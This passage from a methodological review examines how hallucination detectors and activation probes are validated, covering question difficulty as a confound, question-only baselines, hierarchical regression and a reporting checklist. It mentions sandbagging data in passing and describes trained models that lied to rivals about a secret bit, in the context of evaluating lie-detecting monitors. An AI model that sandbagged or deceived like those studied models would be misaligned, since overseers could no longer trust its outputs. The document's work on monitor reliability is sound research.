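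This score had an AUROC of 0.873. The same method reached 0.917 on GPQA-Diamond, with 256 responses per question from Llama-3.3-70B. The published probes of reasoning models that Bulut cites have AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95. The score would be useless as a monitor, since it requires knowing which of the other responses are right, but a probe's combined AUROC should be compared with this baseline.

If anything, the method understates the effect of difficulty. Suppose three of five responses to a problem are right. A right response scores 2/4, because two of the other four are right, while a wrong response scores 3/4. Within a problem, the score therefore always ranks wrong responses above right ones.

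Bulut then reconstructed a probe that Joey David had published in 2025, which predicts from the first four tokens of a response whether the final answer will be right. David reported an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut used a public set of responses from a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 256 responses to each of 128 mathematics problems. The reconstructed probe had an AUROC of 0.849 with all problems combined and 0.496 within problems (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527).

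The combined AUROC uses eight responses per problem, while the within-problem AUROC uses all 256 responses to the 22 problems that had enough correct and wrong responses. Those 22 problems contain 94% of the wrong responses, so excluding the other problems probably loses little information. The within-problem AUROC also stayed close to chance when the probe read later tokens, up to the 512th.

The probe's combined AUROC fell to 0.586 by the 16th token. The probe and certainty behave differently, so this drop does not necessarily conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that question difficulty is easy to read early on. The probe reads the activations at the four most recent tokens, where traces of the prompt may fade as the model writes. Certainty is an average that becomes more informative as it covers more tokens, and its score for ranking questions rose from 0.578 with 100 tokens to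 0.723 with 1,000.

### Is there any early sign of a wrong answer?

A probe trained across problems may learn how difficult each problem is, because that is the strongest signal, and miss a weaker one. So after seeing the main results, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations before training, which removes what all responses to a problem share. The new probe was still at chance at the fourth token and reached 0.556 at the 32nd.

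Probes trained separately for each problem did well on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at the fourth token. In two of these three, the wrong responses were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the right ones, because the model sometimes answered without working through the problem. The three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 wrong responses.

Bulut also ran a preregistered test, fixing the method and the criterion for success before examining the final data. Two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B, solved mathematics problems. A question-only baseline used the problem's difficulty level, its topic, simple counts from its text and which model was answering. Adding fifteen measures from the first 512 tokens, including entropy, surprisal and changes in the activations, raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The gain was 0.026, with a 95% interval of −0.054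 to +0.167.

Bulut warns that such results are "absences of detected gain, not demonstrations of equivalence". The warning is needed because the test had only 33 responses to 17 problems, and a gain of 0.167 would be large. The within-problem result for the reconstructed probe is much stronger evidence, since its interval rules out an average AUROC above 0.527.

At least one study, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), found a stronger early signal. It tested a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The model answered synthetic logic questions, and a probe read the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer. Its combined AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

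On 1,164 further questions, token confidence and simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe. Adding the probe to them raised the AUROC by about 0.05, which could have been due to chance. But when Kirin compared two answers to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. The question's difficulty cannot explain that result, because it is the same for both answers.

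The evidence covers 73 pairs, so even if they are independent, the true rate could be from about 63% to 83%. The same comparison was inconclusive for school mathematics, where the model was right 95% of the time and few questions had both right and wrong answers. It was also inconclusive for a second version of the model.

The signal may partly reflect the model answering too quickly. In Kirin's second set of questions, it was strongest when the wrong answer would come sooner than the right one. This resembles Bulut's finding of answers given without working. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so the text itself also contained much of the information.

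### Shortcuts in the question

Researchers can estimate how much of a detector's performance comes from the question by training a classifier on the question alone. In the sandbagging data discussed earlier, the source of the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.946. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, apply the idea to hallucination benchmarks. They represent each question with a sentence encoder of only 22.7 million parameters, then train a classifier to predict whether Llama 3 8B will answer correctly. The classifier's input includes none of the Llama model's activations or answers.

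On six datasets, it had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83. Seo and colleagues describe several shortcuts that it could use:

- **Topic.** A model that is strong in science and weak in history will be wrong more often on history questions, so recognising the subject is enough to beat chance.
- **Format.** Random guessing gets about half of two-choice questions right but almost no open-ended ones.
- **Incomplete reference answers.** If a question asks for Daniel Bernoulli's field and the reference lists only physics, "mathematics" counts as a hallucination. Questions of this type are then more likely to have a "wrong" label whatever the model knows.

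They compared the question-only classifier with a probe that reads the Llama model's activations just before it answers. For ParaRel, a set of factual questions, they also tested both on topics that were not in the training data.

| Test topics | Question-only classifier | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| Different from training | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |

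Most of the probe's apparent skill on familiar topics could be matched using the question alone, and the probe lost much of that skill on new topics. A monitor that had learned such shortcuts would be less reliable for an operator whose users ask about other subjects.

Seo and colleagues use the difference between the two AUROCs to measure the model's awareness of its own knowledge, and note that this difference grows when shortcuts are harder to use. The raw difference is too crude a measure for that conclusion, because an AUROC of 0.826 leaves less room for improvement than one of 0.576. In both rows, the probe closes about a third of the remaining distance to 1.

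The question-only classifier is also trained on whether the Llama model answered each question correctly, so it can learn which topics that model is weak on. If the activations contain the same information, subtracting the baseline attributes all of it to the question. The baseline shows that a high AUROC is possible without access to the model's internal state, but it doesn't rule out that a probe uses that state.

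*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly small gain when it compares a probe with baselines that use features of the prompt, including the question's broad category, which largely determines how often the models are right. The probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline, a difference within the variation between test runs. The paper suggests a reason to expect less from probes for correctness than from probes for refusal. A model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its activations must reflect the refusal, but whether an answer is right also depends on facts that the model may not represent.

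### When the mix of tasks changes the winner

Scores may also be higher on one dataset than on another because of answer length, format or difficulty. The AUROC for the combined datasets then depends on how many responses come from each.

Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct an extreme case with three tasks in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* Half the responses to each task are right. Method A ranks responses perfectly within every task, but it scores every response to one task, right or wrong, above every response to the next. Method B has an AUROC of 0.708 both within and between tasks.

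If the three tasks are equally common, both answers come from the same task in a third of the pairs. Method A ranks all of these pairs correctly and half of the others, so its combined AUROC is 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.667, which is lower than B's. With only two equally common tasks, A's AUROC is 0.75, which is higher than B's. Method A therefore scores higher than B on every task alone and on every mix of two tasks, but lower when all three are equally common.

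Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for reversals in real data, using 35 uncertainty methods and 11,019 answers by Stable LM 2 12B. The answers came from four tasks: exam questions, conversations about a text, school mathematics and trivia. They searched for examples in about half of the data and used the rest for confirmation. In the confirmation half, one method performed better than the other on all four tasks in 239 pairs of methods. For 66 of those pairs, some mix of the tasks reversed the result.

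On every task, sequence probability beat a score based on whether sampled answers imply one another. Its lead was at least 0.014 on each task and 0.080 when the tasks had equal weight, but it lost by 0.079 on a different mix of tasks.

These counts come from a search for the worst possible mix, which may not resemble any real use. Many reversals also depend on the correctness labels. Of 62 reversals found in the first half of the data, only 13 also appeared in the second half under all three labelling methods. Reversals do not always occur, either. In 15 comparisons of confidence scores for an image classifier, the same score won on every family of image corruption, and it also won on every mix of the families.

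Replacing each score with its rank among responses to the same task removed all 66 reversals. Each method's ranks then have the same distribution on every task, so a method that performs better on each task also performs better on any mix of tasks. Ranking requires knowing which task each response belongs to and discards any useful information about which tasks are harder.

Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, found a reversal without searching for an unfavourable mix. The four parts of their benchmark use audio, images or both, and accuracy ranges across the parts from about 40% to over 80%. The table compares two scores for a Gemini model's answers. Semantic Volume measures how widely the sampled answers spread in meaning, and the grounding score measures how closely the reasoning steps match the audio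 or images.

| Score | Combined AUROC | Average over the four parts |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Volume | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| Grounding | 0.612 | 0.610 |

Ghinassi and colleagues conclude that much of Semantic Volume's lead came from ranking the four parts by difficulty. They prefer the average, on which their grounding score does better. The drop from 0.637 to 0.602 supports their explanation, but the final ranking is much less certain because the averages differ by less than 0.01 and one part has only 200 test questions. Averaging over datasets also does not remove differences between questions. Each question in this benchmark has only one scored answer, so neither column measures performance within a question.

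### What between-question information is good for

Many practical decisions are about how to handle a question, such as whether to send it to a stronger model, ask a person to check it or decline to answer. A signal that identifies hard questions helps with all of these, even if its within-question AUROC is 0.5. Bulut makes the same point and does not conclude that the published probes are useless.

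Zhou and colleagues used early certainty to decide how many responses to generate for each question. Their system stops once 32 responses have high certainty over their first 1,000 tokens, or after 256 responses in total, so it generates fewer responses to easy questions. Compared with always generating 256 responses and taking a majority vote, this used 82.4% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy only from 78.71% to 78.44%. The reduction in tokens came from using certainty to tell easy questions from hard ones. Weighting the votes by certainty over the last 500 tokens, which better separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question, raised accuracy to 79.54%.

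Kirin also found that using the probe to withhold 30% of the answers raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 percentage points. However, once the model had finished several responses to each question, the early probe added no measurable information beyond how much those responses agreed with each other.

A high combined AUROC can be a fair measure of how well a score finds questions that need attention. It is misleading as evidence that a model's internal state reveals whether a particular answer is wrong. To support that claim, researchers need to test several responses to the same question, or at least show that the score beats a strong baseline that uses only the question.

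The baseline also matters in practice. If a monitor only finds hard questions, the alternatives include classifiers like the one Seo and colleagues trained, which need little compute and can run before the model writes any tokens.

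## Whether hierarchical models change the conclusions

A hierarchical model can hold both the question and the answer length fixed in one regression, whereas within-question AUROC doesn't control for length and most length corrections don't control for the question. It also models the variation among tokens, responses, questions and datasets separately, which gives a more realistic idea of how much evidence a study contains.

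### How much evidence the tokens provide

If a study has 100 responses of 300 tokens each, treating the 30,000 tokens as independent observations is pseudoreplication. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares repeated model outputs to a reading experiment in which one participant reads 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations of a single person.

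The design effect measures how much evidence the overlap costs. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, give the formula, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1),

where n is the number of tokens per response and ρ is the correlation between any two tokens in the same response. With ρ = 0.1 and n = 300, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 299 = 30.9. The 30,000 tokens then carry as much information as about 970 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores the grouping is about 5.6 times too small. Longer responses hardly help. With ρ = 0.1, 100 responses can never be worth more than 1,000 independent tokens.

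Unlike the correlation between neighbouring tokens, this ρ includes any shift shared by all tokens in a response. The formula applies only to comparisons between responses, because the shared shift cancels out when researchers compare a hallucinated token with ordinary tokens in the same response.

Responses to the same question are also correlated. With ten responses to each of 200 questions and a within-question correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 2,000 responses provide about as much information as 364 independent ones.

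Grouping also matters when researchers split their data into training and test sets. Kirin reports that an earlier paper on the same looped model had inflated results because it built several rows from each source item and split the rows at random, so the training set contained rows closely related to the test rows. Kirin now splits the data by question and computes confidence intervals by resampling whole questions.

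### When tokens can be rows of data

In some datasets every token has its own label. Snel and Oh used responses in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages, so a regression could have one row per token, grouped by response and question.

Most studies have only one label per response. Villani and colleagues computed an entropy at every token, but each response had a single label, hallucination or not. Copying that label onto the rows for 300 tokens would repeat one observation 300 times. It would also give long responses more weight and change the question to whether a token comes from a wrong response, although most tokens in a wrong response may be harmless.

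In such studies each row of data has to be a response, so researchers have to choose a pooling rule before they fit the model. Any weakness in the pooling rule therefore carries over to the hierarchical model. For example, if averaging across tokens has diluted the signal from a wrong date, adding random effects cannot recover it.

### A regression that separates the two comparisons

Let sᵢⱼ be the score of response j to question i, and ℓᵢⱼ the logarithm of its length. A bar marks the average over all responses to the question. The model is

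log odds of error = β₀ + β_W(sᵢⱼ − s̄ᵢ) + β_B s̄ᵢ + γ_W(ℓᵢⱼ − ℓ̄ᵢ) + γ_B ℓ̄ᵢ + uᵢ.

The last term, uᵢ, is a random intercept. It lets each question be harder or easier than the other terms predict, and the model assumes that these differences follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σᵤ.

| Term | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| β_W | Of two equally long answers to the same question, is the one with the higher score more likely to be wrong? |
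| β_B | Among questions with similar answer lengths, do those with higher average scores have more errors? |
| γ_W | Of two answers to the same question with the same score, is the longer one more likely to be wrong? |
| γ_B | Among questions with similar average scores, do those with longer answers have more errors? |
| σᵤ | How much do questions still differ in difficulty? |

Researchers need evidence about β_W to claim that a model's internal state reveals which of its answers are wrong. An operator who wants to send hard questions to a person can use β_B. If length mediates the effect of uncertainty on error, γ_W will absorb part of the signal's effect, so it helps to fit the model both with and without the length terms.

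One response per question is not enough to estimate β_W or γ_W. If several models answer the same questions, each model needs its own intercept. Lin recommends such crossed effects for designs that combine repeated sessions with a shared set of items.

### Why a random intercept is not enough

Many researchers would fit a simpler model, with a single coefficient for the score and a random intercept for each question. The intercept accounts for difficulty only if difficulty is unrelated to the score. That assumption is likely to fail here, because hard questions tend to have both higher entropy and more errors. *From Packets to Patterns* (2026), a study of people's internet traffic over time, states the same assumption for its own data, that stable differences between participants do not bias the estimates.

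In a linear model the result is easy to work out. Fitting a random intercept amounts to subtracting only part of each question's average from its data. With n responses per question, the share it subtracts is

1 − √(σₑ² / (σₑ² + nσᵤ²)),

where σₑ is the standard deviation within a question. If σₑ and σᵤ are equal, the share is 42% with two responses per question, 70% with ten and 90% with 100. The rest of the difference between questions stays in the score and affects its coefficient, which becomes a mixture of β_W and β_B.

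In 1978 the economist Yair Mundlak proposed adding each group's average as a separate predictor. *Omitted covariates bias and finite mixtures of regression models for longitudinal responses* (2026) explains that this directly models the link between the random intercept and the predictors. The coefficient of the original predictor is then the within-group effect, and the sum of the two coefficients is the between-group effect. The model above contains the same information but is easier to read.

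Another option is to give each question its own unrestricted intercept, known as a fixed effect. This makes no assumption about how difficulty relates to the score, but it provides no estimate of β_B. In logistic regression, it also biases the coefficient when there are few responses per question. With only two per question and many questions, an ordinary fit gives about twice the true coefficient. Conditional logistic regression avoids this bias by comparing only responses to the same question.

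### When the effect itself varies

A random intercept lets questions or models differ in their error rates, and a random slope lets them differ in how strongly the signal predicts errors. In Agnimo and colleagues' study, for example, summed surprisal predicted hallucinations for Mistral-7B but was near or below chance for both Llama models once responses had similar lengths, so a single average coefficient would not describe any of the three models well.

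Random slopes are needed when researchers want to generalise to new models, questions or datasets and the signal may work better on some than on others. Without them, the statistical model treats the effect as constant and gives an interval that is too narrow. Research on reading already uses random slopes. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) predicts brain activity from the surprisal of words in a story, and lets the effect of surprisal vary by person and by story. The researchers began with every random effect the design allowed and removed them one at a time until the fit converged.

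In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model to the scores of seven language models on 15 multilingual benchmarks. On reasoning tasks, 46.3% of the variance came from particular language models doing better or worse on particular benchmarks, more than came from overall differences between language models. A statistical model that only adds a benchmark effect to a language-model effect cannot represent this pattern. If detectors behave similarly, their average ranking would be a poor guide to which one works best on a given dataset.

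### How a sign can reverse

In the following example, a model answers each of three questions 100 times. Within each question, wrong answers have an average entropy 0.05 lower than right ones.

| Question | Mean entropy | Error rate | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.20 | 10% | 0.205 | 0.155 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 40% | 0.420 | 0.370 |
| Hard | 0.60 | 70% | 0.635 | 0.585 |
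| All | 0.40 | 40% | 0.348 | 0.478 |

Across all 300 responses, average entropy is 0.13 *higher* for wrong answers than for right ones. More than half of the wrong answers come from the hard question, where every answer has high entropy, while half of the right answers come from the easy one.

If entropy is normally distributed among the right and wrong answers to each question, with a standard deviation of 0.1, its AUROC is 0.70 for all questions combined and 0.36 within a question. Both patterns appear in the regression, where β_W is −5 and β_B is about +8 per unit of entropy. Raising a question's average entropy by 0.1 roughly doubles the odds of error, while a difference of 0.1 between two answers to the same question lowers the odds by about 40% for the answer with higher entropy.

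Someone who chose the lowest-entropy answer to the hard question would therefore do worse than by choosing at random.

### Few hallucination studies use these models

Few, if any, published studies appear to predict hallucinations by fitting a mixed-effects or Bayesian hierarchical model to a token-level signal or a probe score. Most of the evidence about what such models change comes from related work on hallucination, response length and benchmark scores. In that work, these models have changed the size and certainty of effects more often than their direction.

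The closest study is *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether hedging words such as "I think" predict errors. The researchers asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one with the main subject removed. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Their logistic regressions had random intercepts for question and language model.

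Hedging appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, an odds ratio of 2.6. The mixed model gave an odds ratio of 2.45, with a 95% interval of 1.53 to 3.93, so the conclusion hardly changed. The researchers did not separate differences in hedging within questions from differences between questions, so the odds ratio may still partly reflect models hedging more on hard questions. Hedging also predicted errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.56.

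*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a logistic mixed model to 1,728 trials from six language models, with hallucination as the outcome. All three predictors stayed statistically significant when the researchers treated the six language models as a sample from a larger population. They warn that six models give a very imprecise estimate of how much language models differ.

### Wider intervals, and sometimes narrower ones

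Sadi and colleagues' results show that accounting for groups can weaken or strengthen the evidence, depending on the comparison. The table shows how many standard errors each of two effects is from zero, calculated from the published figures. The middle column treats all 1,169 attempted answers as independent.

| Comparison | Answers treated as independent | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist and general questions | 7.9 | 3.7 |
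| Incomplete and complete versions of a question | 4.4 | 6.9 |

Each question is either specialist or general, so the sample size for comparing the two types is 142 questions, however many models answer them. The incomplete and complete versions share the same question, so removing the differences between questions makes that comparison less noisy. A hierarchical model can improve a test of β_W in the same way, but it usually makes a test of β_B less certain.

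Clustered standard errors are the simplest way to correct the certainty of a result. They add up the residuals within each group before squaring them, so errors in the same direction are not treated as independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them for benchmarks with several questions per passage. Lin reports Miller's finding that standard errors can be too small by a factor of three or more when such groups are ignored. A factor of three corresponds to a design effect of nine, which 17 questions per passage with a correlation of 0.5 would produce.

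Didenko and colleagues also cite Miller's recommendation that studies sampling several answers per question average the scores for each question, then compute the standard error across questions. When two models answer the same questions, Miller advises analysing the difference between their scores on each question. Researchers comparing two detectors on the same responses could do something similar by resampling whole questions and recomputing both AUROCs each time.

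Clustering changes the standard error but not the coefficient, so it doesn't remove confounding. In the reversal example, clustered errors would give a more accurate interval, but the estimated difference would still have the wrong sign for choosing between answers.

Intervals widen most when a claim extends to new groups. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, tested four models on the same question-answering task in several languages. The standard deviation of scores between languages was 5 to 12 points, while repeated sampling of answers and test questions within a language gave an average of only 0.7 to 1.5 points. An interval for performance on languages in general would therefore be about 4 to 15 times as wide as one for the languages tested. Anyone who tests a detector on four datasets and recommends it for all question answering likewise needs the wider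 kind of interval.

Bayesian hierarchical models also change the estimates themselves, by pulling uncertain ones toward the group average. Suppose a detector beats a length-only baseline by an average of 0.03 in AUROC across many datasets, and its true advantage varies with a standard deviation of 0.02. On one small dataset, its measured advantage is 0.12, with a standard error of 0.04. The model would estimate the advantage on that dataset as 0.048, because a true advantage of 0.12 would be far larger than on the other datasets.

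The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES (2025) is a framework for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluation results. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) applies a related model to benchmark prompts grouped by embedding similarity. Both deal with evaluation scores in general, but researchers could use the same approach to estimate how a detector's performance varies across datasets.

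### Smaller effects

The clearest case of a shrinking effect is the link between trace length and errors. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* analyses attempts by people and reasoning models at the visual puzzles in H-ARC. The models' wrong attempts had traces about 2.2 times as long as their right ones, but only about 1.3 times as long when compared within the same puzzle. Most of the raw difference therefore came from hard puzzles, which had longer traces and more errors.

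Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the second figure compares different models on the same puzzle. It does not measure how well length would identify the wrong ones among several answers from one model to the same puzzle.

Adding facts about the question to the baseline can have a similar effect. In one of Kirin's tests, a probe read the activations of a model's response up to its final-answer line. The probe raised the AUROC by 0.095 over a baseline of response length and token confidence (95% interval 0.012 to 0.177). The gain fell to 0.032 (−0.031 to 0.098) when the baseline also included the length of the prompt and the number of reasoning steps the question required. But on another set of 680 questions, the gain barely changed, from 0.111 to 0.106. Kirin's intervals account for the grouping of answers by question, but the test is not a hierarchical model, and prompt length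 and the number of steps may not capture every kind of difficulty.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) finds a larger drop after removing questions on which nearly all models agree. Across all SQuAD questions, the correlation between an item's scores for model performance and model confidence was 0.59. It fell to 0.23 among questions where between 10% and 90% of models succeeded and between 10% and 90% were confident. On some other benchmarks, the correlation changed sign. Very easy and very hard questions may therefore account for much of the apparent link between confidence and performance. But removing the extremes of any variable tends to weaken its correlations, so part of the drop would have occurred anyway.

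### Reversed signs in real data

People took less time on the H-ARC puzzles that they solved more often. But on the same puzzle, successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones, perhaps because some people gave up early. Pooling all the attempts nearly cancelled out these opposite patterns, so time seemed to have little to do with success.

In the same study, the result for language models reversed on Cortes, a set of relational reasoning problems. All six reasoning models wrote longer traces for their wrong answers, but when the researchers held the problem fixed using only the models' answers, right answers had traces about 36% longer than wrong ones.

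This result is fragile because each model made only five to eight errors. When the researchers analysed models and people together on the same 58 problems, wrong answers again had the longer traces. The joint analysis estimated each problem's effect mostly from the much larger human sample, so the sign of the length difference depended on whose answers the researchers used to measure difficulty.

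Both cases concern time or length, not surprisal, entropy or a probe. They show that such reversals occur in practice but not how often they affect hallucination detectors.

### Coefficients that change without confounding

Accounting for individual questions sometimes makes almost no difference. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) gave models exam questions in the original language and in English, then tested whether larger models had a smaller gap between the two. They used questions whose answers do not depend on the region and fitted a logistic model with and without a random intercept for each question.

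| Effect on the log odds of a correct answer | With question intercept | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.430 (0.138 to 0.727) | 0.336 (0.062 to 0.619) |
| Original language instead of English | −0.371 (−0.616 to −0.141) | −0.285 (−0.515 to −0.064) |
| Narrowing of the gap with size | 0.079 (−0.214 to 0.447) | 0.058 (−0.272 to 0.383) |

Every conclusion stayed the same under the hierarchical analysis. Larger models still did better, models still did worse in the original language, and there was still no reliable sign that the gap between languages narrowed with size. Every question appeared in both languages, so differences in question difficulty could not favour either one.

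Even so, the coefficients were about 30% larger when the model included the question intercept. This is probably due to non-collapsibility, a property of logistic regression. Suppose removing a key detail multiplies the odds of error by four on every question.

| Question | Error rate, complete | Error rate, incomplete | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 31% | 4.0 |
| Hard | 90% | 97% | 4.0 |
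| Both together | 50% | 64% | 1.8 |

The odds ratio for the two questions together is only 1.8, although each question appears equally often in both versions and nothing confounds the comparison. This happens because odds ratios do not average the way error rates do. The gap between the pooled and per-question odds ratios widens as questions vary more in difficulty.

Dividing the log odds ratio for a given question by √(1 + 0.346σᵤ²) gives a standard approximation of the overall log odds ratio. A σᵤ of about 1.4 would account for the 30% difference in Romanou and colleagues' results.

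Sadi and colleagues' questions varied much more in difficulty, with a σᵤ of 2.8. Removing the subject from a question raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%. The odds ratio from these rates is 1.69, but the mixed model's estimate was 4.12. The approximation predicts a fall from 4.12 to about 2.1. The remaining gap between 2.1 and 1.69 may come from which incomplete questions the models answered, since they asked for clarification on about a third of them.

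Predicted error rates can be compared across the two models because they have the same meaning in both. Without that comparison, a researcher could mistake the change from 1.69 to 4.12 for evidence that question difficulty had been hiding most of the effect.

Linear regressions do not have this property. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) uses one, with separate intercepts for each model and task, to check its main result. Requiring a response in Spanish or Chinese instead of English still lowered the success rate by about 11 percentage points. In the H-ARC study, five ways of handling the groups all gave negative estimates for the difference between models and people in how length relates to success. The estimates ranged from −0.66 to −0.94, a variation in size of more than 40%.

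### What a hierarchy cannot fix

A study with 10,000 responses from four models has only four observations of how models differ. Lin suggests at least 20 models for stable estimates of their variation, and treating results from fewer than five as descriptions of those models alone. Didenko and colleagues cite a stricter rule of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors. They report that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. Lin points out that no single cutoff suits every design, because the result also depends on the correlation within groups and on whether the groups are equal in size.

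**Questions with only one outcome.** A question that a language model gets right in every response, or wrong in every response, provides no evidence about β_W without further assumptions. Such questions still affect the estimates of β_B and σᵤ, but the data show only that they are very easy or very hard. The estimates of how easy or hard they are depend largely on the assumed normal distribution. With more responses per question, some of these questions would have both right and wrong answers.

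A hierarchical model does not correct biased labels, because it estimates whatever the labels measure. If the labelling method marks long correct answers as wrong, the estimate of γ_W will be too high.

Agreement between raters does not guarantee good labels either. Sadi and colleagues' two raters had a Cohen's kappa of 0.853, but both often marked requests for clarification as wrong answers, against the study's own rules. The team reviewed the labels with help from an AI system and changed 247 of 1,420, nearly all for incomplete questions. With the original labels, the error rate on those questions would have been as high as 68% instead of 52%. Random intercepts for question and model could not have revealed the mistake, because both raters made it consistently.

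## What a validation report should contain

A validation needs several checks because researchers cannot detect biased labels with a hierarchical model, or use a length-only baseline to tell whether a probe merely recognises hard questions. However, most of the checks reuse scores the researchers already have.

| What to report | Error it would expose | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The claim: ranking questions, choosing among answers, flagging tokens or detecting lies | A score that finds hard questions, presented as one that finds wrong answers | Writing it down before the test |
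| Which tokens the researchers scored in training and in testing | A probe fitted on one kind of token and applied to another | Documentation |
| The pooling rule and how they chose it | A rule picked because it did best on the test data | Documentation, and reanalysis with other rules |
| Length distributions of right and wrong responses | A score that separates the two only by length | Reanalysis |
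| The correctness label and its agreement with people at each length | A labelling method that fails long correct answers | New human labels |
| Length-only and question-only baselines | A probe no better than a token count or a topic classifier | Reanalysis, and training a small classifier |
| AUROC within length bins and within questions | A high combined AUROC with no ability to choose between answers | Reanalysis for length; several labelled responses per question |
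| Intervals clustered by question | Related responses treated as independent | Reanalysis |
| False-alarm rates by length at the deployed threshold | A low overall rate that hides a high one for long responses | Reanalysis |
| Results under a changed length distribution | A monitor that fails when an operator asks for brief answers | New responses |

### The claim and the scoring rule

The claim comes first because it determines which other results matter. For example, Movahhedrad and colleagues point out that averaging the AUROCs of separate tasks suits a score that will rank responses only within each task. A score that will rank responses to all tasks together needs a combined AUROC.

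Lin asks psychologists who study language models to state at the outset what type of claim they are making, and to provide more evidence for more ambitious claims. One common failure on Lin's checklist is using evidence that a tool works to support a claim about the model itself. Researchers would make this mistake if they showed that a probe can find hard questions and concluded that it detects what the model knows.

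Researchers validating a lie detector should also report which conversations and labels they used to fit the probe, and whether they refitted it for each condition. They should give the rate of false answers separately for each true answer. Two of the models that Jayabahu trained each gave rivals the same answer every time, whatever the secret bit was. Their overall rates of false answers were 46.5% and 53.5%, which look like occasional lying unless they are broken down by the secret bit.

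The pooling rule can determine whether a signal appears to work. Qiao and colleagues pooled the same token probabilities in several ways, each time scoring the response by its least confident part. The table gives AUROCs for 899 RAGTruth responses and average AUROCs for short answers from four models on four question-answering datasets.

| Part of the response scored | RAGTruth | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
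| One word | 0.375 | 0.807 |
| Two neighbouring words, geometric mean | 0.383 | 0.801 |
| Two neighbouring words, ordinary mean | 0.587 | 0.799 |
| Five neighbouring words, ordinary mean | 0.616 | 0.748 |
| One sentence, ordinary mean | 0.671 | 0.687 |

A team that chose its rule after seeing the RAGTruth results could report 0.67 for a signal that scores 0.37 under another reasonable rule. The best rule for RAGTruth is also the worst for short answers. Researchers should therefore choose the rule on separate data that resemble the intended use, and list the alternatives they tried.

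### Labels, baselines and repeated answers

To check labels by length, people have to relabel a random sample from each length range. About 140 responses per range are enough to estimate a 90% agreement rate to within five percentage points.

A quicker check is to compare the share of answers labelled right with published accuracy. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested four detectors on two models of about 3 billion parameters. The AUROCs were 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.46 to 0.59 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Automatic labelling marked about 60% of the TruthfulQA answers as right, while published accuracy for models of this size is below 30%.

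Mittal and Mittal conclude that the labels failed, not the detectors. The gap in accuracy is a good reason to distrust the labels, although the published figures come from a multiple-choice version of the test. But the detectors may have failed too, because a model can repeat a popular falsehood confidently and consistently. Human labels for a sample of the answers would help show whether the labels, the detectors or both failed.

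Some studies already report parts of this list. *DRIFT* (2026) compares a version of its detector based on the question with one based on the answer. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the question version had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.87, and the answer version was only 0.04 higher on average. Without the question version's results, readers would probably have attributed much more of the detector's performance to the answer.

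*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports both within-question and combined AUROC for three detectors. On TruthfulQA, HARP's within-question AUROC was noticeably lower than its combined AUROC. On a second dataset, the two figures were close for all three detectors. The other methods in the comparison give every answer to a question the same score, so their within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5.

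Within-question tests need a fair amount of data. With 100 questions that each have five right and five wrong responses, the 95% interval for an uninformative score's AUROC is about 0.46 to 0.54. Researchers would have to sample more than 100 questions to find 100 with such mixed responses, because a model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* reports results by length in a useful format. For each length range, it gives the AUROC, its margin of error, and the share of outputs that are hallucinated, which rises from 45% in the shortest quarter to 70% in the longest. Readers can then see how well length alone predicts hallucination.

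Qiao and colleagues also paired hallucinated and faithful RAGTruth responses of similar length, from the same task and scored by the same model. Their two-word score ranked the hallucinated response as riskier in 52.3% of these pairs, close to chance, compared with an AUROC of 0.587 over all responses. Holding the task fixed may account for part of the drop. The false-alarm rate still rose for the longest responses, even though this score was less correlated with length than the one-word score. A validation report should therefore include false-alarm rates at each length, even when a score's correlation with length is low.

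### A model report of a failed validation

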